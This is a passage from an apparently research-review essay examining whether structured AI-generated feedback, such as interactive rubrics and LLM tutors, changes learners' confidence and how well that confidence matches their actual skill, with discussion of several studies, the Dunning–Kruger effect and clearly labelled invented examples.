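|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People without AI overestimated themselves just as much. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 problems and people's estimates of their own scores by 3.5, so confidence rose about as much as performance. The two groups were also about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with 50% by chance. Koch's claim that the gap between performance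 and self-assessment widens with AI holds only for the comparison with the earlier sample.

Confidence that rises in step with performance is less reassuring if the improvement comes from the tool. The people with ChatGPT solved 3.6 more problems, but their own skill at logic had not improved by that much. If they had made the same higher guesses about their work without it, they would have been badly overconfident. The unchanged guesses in the first study suggest that people can distinguish their own skill from the tool's help, at least when the tool answers multiple-choice questions for them and its contribution is obvious.

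Separating the writer's contribution from the model's is harder in essays than in logic problems. A revised paragraph may contain the writer's idea, the model's opening sentence, and a phrase that the writer changed after reading a suggestion. Nobody could say exactly how many points each contributed. People managed this separation on logic problems, but they may therefore be unable to do it in writing, especially when the feedback is about their own text, since every improvement starts from something they wrote.

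AI practice does not always leave people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling (2026)*, 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-item final test, and all five groups underestimated their scores on average. People who had no AI guessed too low by 0.93 items, and those who had an AI assistant without any added safeguard guessed too low by 0.53. The AI users were slightly more confident relative to their scores, consistent with the worry about overconfidence, but this brought their average prediction closer to their actual average score. The differences among the groups were also small enough to be chance.

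### Whether the writers earned their confidence

Supporters of structured feedback have a good reply in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, where the group whose confidence rose most also improved most at revising without help. That group, which used the interactive rubric, improved by about 10 points, compared with 4 for the plain-text group. Because participants revised unaided, the gain cannot be the model's work. The obvious explanation for people gaining skill and confidence in the same hour is that they noticed their own improvement.

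The pattern is also the reverse of the one in the physics classes, where the students who struggled more learned more but felt worse about it. In the writing experiment, the plain-text group had the least guidance and went through the most rounds of revision, yet they both felt worse and learned less. Some difficulty is useful because it makes people think through a problem, but resubmitting an essay and getting nearly the same comment back may just be frustrating.

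People who used the interactive rubric got better at revising alone, so it did not leave them worse off when it was gone. That is a good result by the standard of a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Koch describes. Nearly a thousand students in that experiment practiced with tutors based on GPT-4. Students with a plain version did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later test that they took alone. A version designed to protect learning raised practice performance by 127% and avoided much of the later harm.

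One objection is that the structured-feedback group had only learned the grading criteria. The language model that scored the unaided essays used the criteria this group had just spent an hour studying, while the plain-text group had never seen the full table. The objection has some merit, but a second scoring prompt, which asked for a single overall score without the table of levels, produced almost the same gap between the groups. And if the criteria describe good writing, learning to meet them is a large part of learning to write.

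A more serious problem is that the argument compares group averages. Take four invented writers who all used the interactive rubric:

| Writer | Change in confidence (points on the scale) | Change in unaided revising (marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | +2 | 0 |
| Dev | +2 | 0 |
| Elif | 0 | +20 |
| Finn | 0 | +20 |

The group gained an average of one point of confidence and 10 marks of skill, but the added confidence belongs to two writers who learned nothing, while the other two learned a great deal without noticing. The averages would be the same if every writer had gained one point and 10 marks, so they can make the confidence look earned. Bai and colleagues report averages for the three groups, and these fit both cases equally well.

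Skill and confidence both rose more with the interactive rubric than with plain text, but this is weak evidence that the gain in skill caused the gain in confidence, since the feedback could have raised each separately. Explanations of why a paragraph scored 2 instead of 3 might teach people to revise, while the pleasure of watching a score climb might make them feel capable. People who paid close attention to the explanations would then gain mostly skill, and those who mainly accepted suggestions would gain mostly confidence. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the writers who gained the most confidence also improved the most at revising without help.

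The timing of the test is another difficulty. The whole session lasted an hour, and people wrote the final essay unaided straight after revising two with feedback, so they could still remember the level descriptions and some of the suggestions. In every group, the last essay was also on the same topic as the one they had revised alone at the start. Kobler and colleagues cite research showing that students confuse how easily something comes to mind now with how firmly they have learned it. Researchers who test within the hour can make the same mistake.

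Suppose that a writer's unaided revisions would earn 65 before the session, 75 just afterwards, and 68 a month later, when she has forgotten most of the rubric. If she expects 75 both at the end of the session and a month later, her confidence is accurate at first but too high by the end, even though it hasn't changed. She might equally well lose confidence as she forgets. Cao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also gave their final tests in the same session, so their results don't show how long the learning lasted.

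The writers may also have been rating their confidence in revising with the rubric at hand. A rise in that confidence would be justified, because people produced much better essays with the rubric. The order of the session is some evidence that they meant revising alone, since they filled in the closing questionnaire just after revising the final essay without help. But the same questionnaire asked how helpful the tool's features had been, which could easily have reminded them of the tool.

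Asking writers to predict their scores both with and without the tool, as Fernandes and colleagues did, would separate confidence in using the tool from confidence in their own skill. A writer might expect 90 on her next essay with the tool's rubric and 70 without it, and be right about both. Her high confidence with the tool would do no harm on an exam without it, because she would expect 70 there. The worry applies to a writer who expects 90 in both cases. If the rise that Bai and colleagues measured was mostly confidence in working with the tool, it may be very weak evidence about whether people overrate their own skill.

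## Whether structure is what changes confidence

The interactive rubric had a different layout from the plain-text comment, but it also gave writers more help, so the layout may not be what raised their confidence. Showing that structure caused the difference would require two groups that received the same help in different layouts. Bai and colleagues had no such pair, although their third group, which had a read-only rubric, comes closer.

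### What else differed between the groups

| | Plain text | Read-only rubric | Interactive rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | A whole number from the model | A sum of the levels reached on each criterion | The same sum |
| Criteria and levels | Hidden, though the comment might mention a criterion | Visible | Visible |
| Remarks on the essay itself | Two or three sentences | None | Reasons for each level, on request |
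| Suggested changes | By typing a request to a chat model | By typing a request to a chat model | Also at a click, with a reason for each change |

The model assessed every essay on the same four criteria, and all three groups could review its suggested changes in the text.

The rubric's level descriptions alone total about 240 words. People with the interactive rubric also opened an average of about nine explanations of why the essay did or did not reach a level, and about three example revisions. They may have become more confident because they knew more about the essay. If so, a few good paragraphs with the same information might have worked as well.

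The two kinds of feedback also differed in how finely their scores could change. With the weights in the experiment, moving up one rubric level added 7.5 points for content or language use and 5 points for organization or vocabulary. A rubric score therefore stayed the same until an essay improved enough to reach the next level, while the plain-text score could change by a single point. If seeing a score rise builds confidence, this difference could matter even to writers who looked only at the number.

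Comparing the plain-text group with the interactive-rubric group doesn't isolate any of these factors. Comparing the two rubric groups leaves fewer possible causes, because both saw the same table and the same kind of score. Any difference in confidence between them would have to come from the explanations or the easier revising, though we couldn't tell which.

The best test of structure is the comparison between plain text and the read-only rubric, since both groups had to type their requests for changes. But the feedback also differed in content. A writer with the read-only rubric could see that her organization was at level 2 but not what in her essay had led to that rating, so she had more general information than a plain-text writer but less about her own work.

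Confidence did not fall in the read-only group, which is some evidence that a visible set of criteria helps. But this group was significantly more confident than the plain-text group only about using rubrics, which the plain-text group had not done. Its confidence in writing, reviewing and revising did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

That result is much less informative than it sounds. Because they made many comparisons, Bai and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.2% of the time. With 16 people in each group, two averages have to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations to pass a simple test at that threshold, which would put the average person in one group above about 88% of the other. A table could therefore have a substantial effect on confidence without the difference counting as significant.

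Showing people a rubric also does not guarantee that they use it. The read-only participant who had worked on the essay's content to meet the standard said they "didn't really use the rubrics much" because the descriptions were too general.

Bai and colleagues ran a companion experiment in which 36 people designed grading rubrics from scratch and received the same three kinds of feedback on them. The interactive version raised confidence in designing rubrics significantly more than the read-only version. Both groups saw the same table, so structure cannot explain that difference. But people with the interactive version could replace their whole draft with one the model had written, and nobody tested whether they could design a rubric alone afterwards.

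In that experiment, people rated the helpfulness of the read-only table at 1.1 on a scale from −3 to +3, against 1.7 for plain text, although a gap of that size may be chance. Bai and colleagues suggest that scores without explanations frustrate people. If so, a table that only splits one verdict into four smaller ones may not help much.

### Thirteen thousand students in three cohorts

A much larger study seems at first to support the idea that structure changes confidence. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of offering AI help to 13,037 university students. The students wrote study materials for their classmates, such as multiple-choice questions, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before submitting each item.

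In the first cohort, students could request a single set of comments, with strengths and suggestions for improvement under separate headings. The second cohort got no automatic comments but could open a chat with a model at any time. The third had a staged workflow, in which students received comments, chose which suggestions to pursue, discussed those with the model and then revised.

| Cohort | Students | Confidence, out of 5 | Work with a confidence rating | Classmates' rating of the work, out of 5 |
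|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static comments, first semester of 2025 | 3,723 | 4.13 | 97% | 4.19 |
| Optional AI help, second semester of 2025 | 3,951 | 4.03 | 31% | 4.24 |
| Staged workflow, first semester of 2026 | 5,363 | 4.20 | 82% | 4.33 |

The staged workflow counts as structured feedback because students could act on one suggestion at a time. Confidence was highest in that cohort, but the advantage over static comments was only 0.07 points, the same as if seven in every hundred students had chosen a rating one point higher. With more than 36,000 ratings, even a gap that small is statistically significant.

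These figures do not replicate the fall in confidence after plain-text feedback. Students rated each piece of work only once, near the end of the process, so the ratings cannot show whether their confidence had risen or fallen. The researchers also did not randomly assign students to the three versions. Each cohort used the version the platform offered that semester, and the cohorts may have differed in their courses, ability or experience with AI.

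The third cohort also used a newer model than the first two, GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-4o mini, so students in the staged workflow may have been more confident because the advice was better. Alsaiari and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the workflow from that of the model.

The missing ratings could easily explain the optional-help cohort's low average, since more than two thirds of its work has no rating. If students would have rated that work about 4.17 on average, the cohort's overall average would have matched the static-comments cohort's 4.13. Students who skip a rating may well differ from those who give one, so a small difference between rated and unrated work is plausible.

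Students never opened the optional help for 99% of their work, and they edited only 32 of 15,548 pieces after asking for it. This cohort therefore had almost no AI feedback, so comparing it with the first cohort roughly compares no comments with static comments. The students with comments were slightly more confident, which does not support the idea that unstructured feedback generally lowers confidence.

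The static comments were also gentler than the plain-text feedback in the essay experiment. They included a section on strengths, and the model reviewed each draft only once, so students did not keep revising while their score stayed the same. If flat scores discouraged the essay writers, the static comments should have been less discouraging.

Confidence may also be a poor sign of good work. The optional-help cohort was less confident than the static-comments cohort, but classmates rated its work slightly higher. The help itself is unlikely to have improved the work, because so few students opened it.

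The two averages also cover different sets of work, because 96% of the pieces in the optional-help cohort have a rating from classmates but only 31% have a confidence rating. Members of each cohort judged their own cohort's work, so slightly more generous ratings in one cohort could produce the same 0.05-point gap.

Structure seems to have affected what students did more than how they felt. They edited 29% of their work after feedback in the staged workflow and 19% after static comments, although the researchers counted edits more broadly there than for static comments. Students in the staged workflow selected no suggestions for 37% of their work, so the average of 4.20 includes many students who skipped the structured part.

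### Changing the advice but not the layout

An earlier study from the same research group kept the layout fixed and changed the wording instead. Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025), in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, randomly assigned 329 students in a design and programming course to receive one of three kinds of AI feedback for a semester. All the feedback had a summary, a list of strengths and suggestions for improvement, and only the suggestions varied.

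Directive suggestions specified what students should change, such as expanding the shorter wrong answers in a multiple-choice question so that the right one did not stand out. Metacognitive suggestions prompted students to think about their own work, such as whether the question made sense without the answer options. Hybrid suggestions did both and were the longest.

| Suggestions | Average length | Work revised after feedback | Confidence, out of 5 |
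|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 83 words | 21.1% | 3.63 |
| Metacognitive | 97 words | 12.1% | 3.25 |
| Hybrid | 134 words | 27.5% | 3.55 |

The kind of advice affected how often students revised, but it had no detectable effect on their confidence. If all three kinds affected confidence equally, chance would produce differences at least this large 62% of the time. The quality of the finished work also did not differ significantly between the three kinds.

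The trial is too imprecise to show that neither length nor wording matters when the layout stays the same, and it could have missed an effect large enough to interest a teacher. The 95% confidence interval for the directive group runs from 2.94 to 4.32, and the gap of 0.38 between directive and metacognitive advice is more than five times the gap between the staged and static cohorts.

Alsaiari and colleagues conclude that none of the three kinds of feedback reduced students' confidence in their work. Their data cannot support this, because every group received feedback and students rated their confidence only afterward. Confidence could have fallen by the same amount in all three groups. A rating before the feedback would also have made the comparison between groups more precise, because ratings differed greatly from student to student.

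### When less feedback goes with more confidence

A language-learning experiment suggests that people don't gain confidence simply because they receive more help. If they did, shorter feedback should leave them less confident. In *From belief to evidence*, Lu, Yang and colleagues taught a Chinese grammar pattern to 91 American university students and excluded from the analysis seven who already knew it. In one exercise, students had to use the pattern to tell a robot to do a chore.

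After each practice answer, some students saw a model answer, some an explanation of the grammar, some both and some neither. Those who received feedback then estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely they were to use the pattern correctly on a later test. The researchers had written all the feedback in advance, so it didn't depend on what the student wrote.

Students who saw only the model answer spent the least time and reported stronger confidence than those with more complex feedback. On a test the next day, they gained about 20 points more out of 100 than students who saw only the explanation. Adding the explanation to the model answer brought no further benefit, although 48 of the 56 Chinese instructors who answered a survey question about it expected the combination to work best.

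The evidence for an advantage in learning is weaker than that summary suggests. The groups did not differ significantly on the same-day test, and no two groups differed clearly a week later. The main analysis also did not show that any kind of feedback was better than none. Students did not rate their confidence before the feedback, so those with the model answer may have lost less confidence than the others.

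Even so, neither length nor structure easily explains the result. The explanation listed the features of the grammar pattern, so it was arguably more structured than the model answer. But the model answer gave students a concrete example to compare with their own sentences, so they could see whether they had used the pattern in the same way.

The interactive rubric offered something similar in its example revisions, which writers rated as more helpful than the explanations of their grades. Perhaps those examples raised confidence and the rubric's table format mattered little. But examples do not always reassure people. An intermediate student can write a correct sentence about cleaning a table but may not be able to write a polished essay, and the Korean students who saw ChatGPT's improved versions of their sentences came to rate their own writing lower.

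### What earlier research on guidance and rubrics adds

Confidence gained from structured help can also last only a few minutes. In *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024) asked 356 people to solve school mathematics problems with a chatbot based on GPT-3. Most first received guidance on using it, such as a list of tips or examples of useful conversations. The rest read only a basic description of how language models work.

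On a seven-point scale, people's confidence in using a language model for mathematics rose from 4.51 to 5.19 after this introduction and an example problem. After four more problems, it fell to 4.57. The same rise and fall occurred among people who received no guidance, so the guidance probably did not cause it. Working through one example may have been enough to make the tool look easy.

Participants' confidence in their own mathematics barely moved, from 5.04 to 5.16, so they seem to have changed their opinion of the tool but not of themselves. The comparison with essay writing is loose, because guidance on using a chatbot is not feedback on someone's work, but the result is still a reason not to measure confidence straight after people receive help. Bai and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving their final questionnaire after people had revised an essay alone.

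In a separate classroom study, Kumar and colleagues gave 145 computer science students random combinations of four kinds of guidance. Students who received a list of suggestions gained about half a point of confidence in the course topic, while those without the list hardly changed. But the researchers measured ten outcomes for each kind of guidance, and about two of those 40 comparisons would look this large by chance. Kumar and colleagues treat the study as exploratory.

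Rubrics were in use long before language models, but classroom research has not settled whether they build confidence. Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of rubrics on academic performance, self-regulated learning, and self-efficacy*, found only three studies of self-efficacy that they could combine in their meta-analysis. On average, rubrics raised self-efficacy by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to put the average student with a rubric above about 57% of students without one.

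The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from −0.81 to 0.91. At the lower end, the average student with a rubric would have higher self-efficacy than only 21% of students without one, and at the upper end, higher than 82%. Rubrics could substantially lower self-efficacy, substantially raise it, or have no effect. The evidence that they improve academic performance is much better, with an interval entirely above zero.

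*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers, suggests that the table is only part of what makes a rubric work. In the most successful classroom uses, teachers explained what the rubric meant and how to use it for improvement, and students produced work, received feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised.

Success in that review meant better performance, so it is indirect evidence about confidence. The review still suggests that the read-only table was a weak version of a rubric, because nobody explained how its general descriptions applied to the particular essay. To find out what structure can do on its own, researchers would have to separate its effect from the effect of such explanations.

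### An experiment that could separate the causes

A factorial experiment would do this. It varies several factors at once and assigns people at random to every combination. Three factors seem most worth testing:

- **Structure.** The same sentences appear either as a paragraph or in a table with one row for each criterion.
- **Length.** The feedback is either about 60 words long or about 240.
- **Responsiveness.** The feedback either mentions what has changed since the last draft or judges each draft afresh. A responsive comment might be "the buses no longer interrupt the argument about sleep".

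Combining these three factors gives eight versions. Every writer would have the same tools for revising, and every version would calculate the overall score the same way, because otherwise a group might gain confidence just from seeing its scores move more often. The responsive feedback would also have to show clearly when a revision had improved nothing, since false encouragement would be a fourth factor.

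Researchers testing the effect of structure would need to check the wording of the feedback carefully. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, tried to vary one element at a time in feedback on biology questions for 321 high school students. When they told the model to be more positive, more than half of its comments lacked concrete advice on what to correct. Students who received the positive version were less likely to get the question right on their next try than those who received the standard version, but either the praise or the missing advice could explain that.

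To avoid this, researchers could have the model write one full evaluation of each draft and then produce all eight versions from it. Human readers could check that the long table and the long paragraph contain the same advice and that the short versions keep the most important points.

Suppose the experiment produced these invented changes in confidence, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Short, each draft afresh | Long, each draft afresh | Short, mentions changes | Long, mentions changes |
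|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Table | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

Mentioning changes raises confidence more than structure does. Averaged over the other factors, mentioning changes adds 0.5, the table adds 0.2 and the extra length adds 0.1. Someone who compared only the short paragraph that judges each draft afresh with the long table that mentions changes would see a difference of 0.8 and might wrongly credit all of it to structure.

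The design also needs fewer writers than three separate experiments, because every writer counts toward all three comparisons. About 350 writers in total would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations for any one factor, while separate experiments would need about 350 each. Detecting whether one factor changes the effect of another would take about 1,400 writers for a difference of the same size.

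Writers should rate their confidence before the first draft and after every score. A ninth group that revised without feedback would show how much confidence shifts from an hour of revising alone.

If most of the benefit came from mentioning changes, a model could keep its feedback in ordinary prose and add a sentence about what had improved. If the table helped only with long feedback, by making a lot of advice manageable, there would be little reason to use one for a two-sentence comment.

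## Whether confidence matches skill better after feedback

Explaining why feedback raises confidence would not show whether people judge themselves more accurately afterwards. Bai and colleagues could not test this because they measured confidence and essay quality on different scales. Other researchers have compared people's opinions of their ability with their performance and found that the two often differ widely, even before feedback.

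### How closely self-ratings follow performance

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means performance rises exactly in line with self-ratings.

With a correlation of 0.29 between students' ratings of their own ability and their performance, the student with the higher self-rating in a random pair would also be the better performer about 59% of the time (if both measures follow a bell curve), compared with 50% by chance. A teacher who tried to find weak writers by asking students whether they felt weak would miss many of them.

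The correlation was 0.63 for language competence, enough to win the bet 72% of the time, but only 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's face whether they are lying. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains part of the difference. Language learners get feedback constantly, while people seldom find out whether a stranger was lying. But the difference may also arise because language tests tend to have clear right answers, such as the meaning of a word. Each figure comes from a single meta-analysis.

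Revising an essay is probably one of the harder skills to judge in oneself. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.20 for complex tasks and 0.32 for simple ones. It was 0.22 when another person judged the performance and 0.30 when it was measured with an objective test. Broad self-ratings had a correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for specific ones. "I am confident in revising" is a fairly broad statement, so it may track skill less closely than a prediction about one essay would. These comparisons are rough because each rests on only two to seven meta-analyses.

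Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings correlated with performance about equally whether people made them before a task (0.27) or after it (0.29). Bol and Hacker's report that people judge their performance more accurately afterwards can also be true, because predictions can become more accurate without changing the correlation. If everyone in a class finds a test hard and lowers their prediction by 10 marks, the predictions may end up much closer to the results, but the correlation stays the same because every prediction moved by the same amount. For the same reason, a correlation cannot show whether people generally overrate or underrate themselves.

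### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

The best-known claim about who overrates themselves comes from Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They tested Cornell University students on humor, logic and grammar and asked them to rank themselves against their peers. For the humor test, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians.

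The bottom quarter of students on that test scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. The bottom quarters on the other tests made similar overestimates. The top quarter on that test placed themselves somewhat too low.

Kruger and Dunning explain this with a "dual burden". People need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as they do to notice an ungrammatical one. Similarly, a writer who cannot see that a paragraph goes off topic will both leave it in and think the essay is fine.

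*Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) describes a simpler explanation from the critics Krueger and Mueller, based on regression to the mean. People who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure that is only loosely related to it. If self-ratings are a poor guide to performance, people with very low or very high scores will usually have self-ratings closer to the average.

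Suppose everyone has the same limited insight. Half the time, people guess their percentile exactly, and the other half they pick a random number between 0 and 100, which averages 50. Someone at the 12th percentile will guess (12 + 50) / 2 = 31 on average. Now suppose everyone also places themselves 10 points too high on average.

| | Actual percentile | Average guess | Average guess with 10 points of flattery |
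|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorer | 12 | 31 | 41 |
| High scorer | 88 | 69 | 79 |

In the last column, the low scorer's guess is 29 points too high and the high scorer's is only 9 points too low. Both guessed in the same way, so this difference doesn't show that the low scorer has much less self-knowledge. Kruger and Dunning had argued that regression alone would produce equally large errors at the top and the bottom, whereas they found much larger ones at the bottom. A general tendency to rate oneself above average is enough to produce that imbalance.

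Luck on the test adds to the effect. A student who usually scores 60 may predict a 60, then have a bad day and score 45. That score puts her among the low scorers, and her prediction counts as overconfidence.

In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) studied 665 economics students in Moscow who predicted their marks halfway through a statistics exam and could earn a bonus for coming within three marks of the result. The average prediction, 38.6, was close to the average mark, 39.8, but weak students tended to guess too high and strong students too low. Magnus and Peresetsky attribute this pattern to the limits of the scale. A student who usually scores 97 out of 100 cannot overestimate her mark by more than three points, but she can easily underestimate it by ten. A model with only random errors and limits near 0 and 100 reproduced the pattern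 closely, so they conclude that it needs no psychological explanation.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The model best matches the students' curve with random errors of about 30 marks, but the actual gaps between predictions and results had a standard deviation of only 13 marks. With errors of about 13 marks, the model still fits the weak students well but fits the strong students, of whom there were few, less well.

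*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) replies to other critics and argues that the pattern survives when researchers remove the statistical artifacts. For example, Feld and colleagues sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam they were judging, so bad luck on that exam could no longer make a student look both weak and overconfident. The pattern shrank but did not disappear.

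This deals with luck on the exam, but partly random guesses like those in the table would still produce the pattern. Better evidence against that possibility comes from Jansen and colleagues, who gave logic and grammar quizzes, each to more than 3,500 people. According to Dunning, in the model that best predicted people's misjudgments, low scorers were worse at telling whether their answers were right.

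Gignac and Zajenkowski found that people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount at every level of intelligence. Hiller argues that this result probably came from how the researchers converted people's answers to an IQ scale.

Dunning adds that the misjudgment is real, whether students lack insight or just guess badly. Among more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower on an exam had expected a B− on average. Students who are about to fail need to know it in either case.

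The cause still matters for choosing feedback. If people's opinions of themselves are mostly noisy, a few more scores should help, because errors in the scores will tend to cancel out. If weak writers cannot recognize weak writing, scores may correct their opinion of one essay but leave them still unable to judge the next. They would also need to learn what a good essay looks like.

Regression to the mean can also make useless feedback look effective. Suppose a writer's revised essays usually earn 60 marks, and she expects 65. By bad luck, her first essay earns 50, so she seems overconfident by 15 marks. Her next essay earns her usual 60, and the gap shrinks to 5, although she still expects 65. Researchers who gave feedback only to the most overconfident writers would see many such improvements. They would need a similar group without feedback to measure how much of the improvement would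 have happened anyway.

### How the same fall can be a correction or a harm

Grace and Hugo are invented writers who both revise at a level of 60 marks without help. After a session with feedback, both revise at 64, and both estimate their own level 12 marks lower than before.

| | Own estimate | Actual level | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, before | 75 | 60 | 15 too high |
| Grace, after | 63 | 64 | 1 too low |
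| Hugo, before | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Hugo, after | 48 | 64 | 16 too low |

Grace had overrated herself and is now nearly accurate, while Hugo was accurate before and now badly underrates a skill that has improved. He may avoid writing tasks that he could do well. To be accurate at the end, Grace needed to lower her estimate by 11 marks and Hugo needed to raise his by 4, but a study that recorded only the change in confidence would show no difference between them.

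Averaging Grace's and Hugo's errors does not reveal much about what the feedback did. Neither of them went from moderate overconfidence to moderate underconfidence, but their average error did, going from 7.5 marks too high to 8.5 too low. If we ignore the direction of the errors, the average size goes from 7.5 to 8.5, which suggests that the feedback hardly mattered. To see its effect, researchers would have to compare each person's error before and after.

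The writers who got plain-text feedback in the essay experiment could have been mostly like Grace, mostly like Hugo, or a mix of both.

### Whether confidence and skill move together

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured both confidence and skill before and after feedback. In the study, 94 novice counselors chatted by text with patients simulated by a language model. Each counselor chatted with one patient for 10 minutes, practiced with another for 20 minutes, and then chatted with a third for 10 minutes.

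The researchers randomly assigned counselors to practice either alone or with AI feedback on their replies. The feedback identified strengths and weaknesses in skills such as empathy and asking questions. For a weak reply, it explained what to improve and suggested an alternative. This counts as structured feedback because counselors could look at one reply and one skill at a time.

Louie and colleagues measured skill with language models trained on experts' annotations to find the replies that used each skill well. They measured confidence with a questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 7. One part covered "exploration skills", such as listening, asking open questions and reflecting the patient's feelings back.

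| Change from first chat to last | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with strong empathy | −9.6 percentage points | +5.4 |
| Replies with strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Replies that reflected the patient's words well | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Confidence in exploration skills | +0.36 points | +0.13 |

Counselors who practiced alone became more confident in their exploration skills while their replies became less empathetic. The difference in empathy between them and the counselors who received feedback was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in confidence, on this and the other two parts of the questionnaire, were small enough to be due to chance. The feedback therefore improved at least one skill without reliably changing the counselors' confidence.

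The counselors who got feedback asked better questions and reflected the patient's words better after the session than before it, while their confidence in these skills hardly rose. This is some evidence against the worry that structured feedback inflates confidence. But they were compared with counselors who got no feedback, so we can't tell whether a plain-text comment would have done better or worse.

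Louie and colleagues also compared confidence with skill by ranking all the confidence ratings from 0 to 99, doing the same for performance, and subtracting one rank from the other. In exploration skills, the group that practiced without feedback went from 11.6 points underconfident to 5.7 points overconfident. The group with feedback showed no significant change.

These results do not establish that feedback kept people's confidence realistic. One group changed clearly and the other did not, but that does not show that the groups differ. When Louie and colleagues compared the two changes directly, they found a difference that chance alone would match or exceed about 19% of the time. For "action skills" such as making suggestions, neither group's calibration changed reliably.

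The ranks also compare counselors only with one another, so they don't show whether anyone is overconfident in the usual sense. Across the whole study, the average confidence rank and the average performance rank are the same, so overconfidence and underconfidence must cancel out. If every counselor had added two points to their confidence ratings, the ranks would not have changed. A group that is "5.7 points overconfident" ranks higher in confidence than in skill relative to everyone else in the study, but its members might all underestimate or all overestimate their skill.

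The practice-only group also shows the risk of using calibration as a goal, because its average error shrank from 11.6 points to 5.7 even though its empathy declined. Part of that decline may have come from the last patient, who was less open about their feelings and so may have led counselors to ask for information instead of showing empathy. Both groups met the same patient, so this does not explain the difference in empathy between them.

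Structured feedback could also discourage counselors. One who got suggestions for six of seven replies said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI." Louie and colleagues suggest grouping similar mistakes and showing one example of each, so counselors get the same lesson with less criticism.

### Whether the more confident people are the more skilled

A group's average confidence can be about right even if its weakest members are the most confident. In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) report a change in how confidence and skill were related across students. They taught 22 students with some programming experience to ask a chatbot for tutoring instead of finished answers. A good request had six parts, including the student's level, the exact difficulty, and an instruction not to give away the solution.

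The students wrote one part at a time, and a language model checked each part against set criteria and identified what was missing. After three failed attempts, they saw a sample answer. Before and after the lesson, they rated their ability to use language models for learning and wrote three requests, which the researchers graded.

Before the lesson, the correlation between confidence and performance was −0.15, so the more confident students did no better and perhaps slightly worse. Afterwards it was 0.54. Average confidence also rose, from 3.72 to 4.63 out of 5, and the students' requests improved on all six parts. Structured feedback appears to have made the students more skilled, more confident and better at judging themselves.

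But the study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking a similar test twice. With only 22 students, both correlations are also very uncertain. The true value could plausibly have been anywhere from about −0.54 to 0.29 before the lesson and from 0.15 to 0.78 after it. Xiao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.032 for the later correlation, which matches about 16 pairs of scores rather than 22. Some students may therefore be missing from that correlation, which would make it even less certain.

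Before the lesson, students also could not have known how the researchers would grade them. No one's first requests told the chatbot what role to play, although this was one of the six parts. A student who was good at learning from a chatbot in her own way could reasonably rate herself highly and still get a low grade. After the lesson, everyone knew the criteria. The higher correlation may therefore reflect students learning what counted as a good request more than gaining insight into their general ability.

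Writers can hardly judge whether their revisions are good if they don't know what a good revision involves. A rubric might help them judge their essays, as the criteria did here, but only on the qualities it covers.

A higher correlation can also occur alongside widespread overconfidence. With average confidence at 4.63 out of 5, more than half the students must have chosen the top rating, so the correlation depends heavily on the minority who didn't. Yet in the final grades, students earned on average only 62% of the credit for describing the chatbot's role and 65% for stating their own level. The least confident students may have been the weakest while most of the class still overestimated its skill.

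### Whether people are surer when they are right

Feedback can also make confidence more informative without changing its average level. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 native Czech speakers read pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4o. For each of 17 pairs, they chose the text they thought a person had written and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Some participants, chosen at random, found out after every answer whether they were right, while the others saw their results only at the end.

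| | Feedback after each answer | No feedback until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Average confidence was practically the same in the two groups, but it related to accuracy differently. Without feedback, accuracy fell with each extra point of confidence, for instance from 55% to about 52%, and people were right less than half the time when they gave the highest rating. With feedback, accuracy rose slightly with each extra point, for instance from 65% to 67%.

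That rise is small enough to be due to chance. Stronger evidence suggests that feedback removed the harmful relationship between confidence and error. The gap between the two trends is about three times its standard error, or typical chance variation, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

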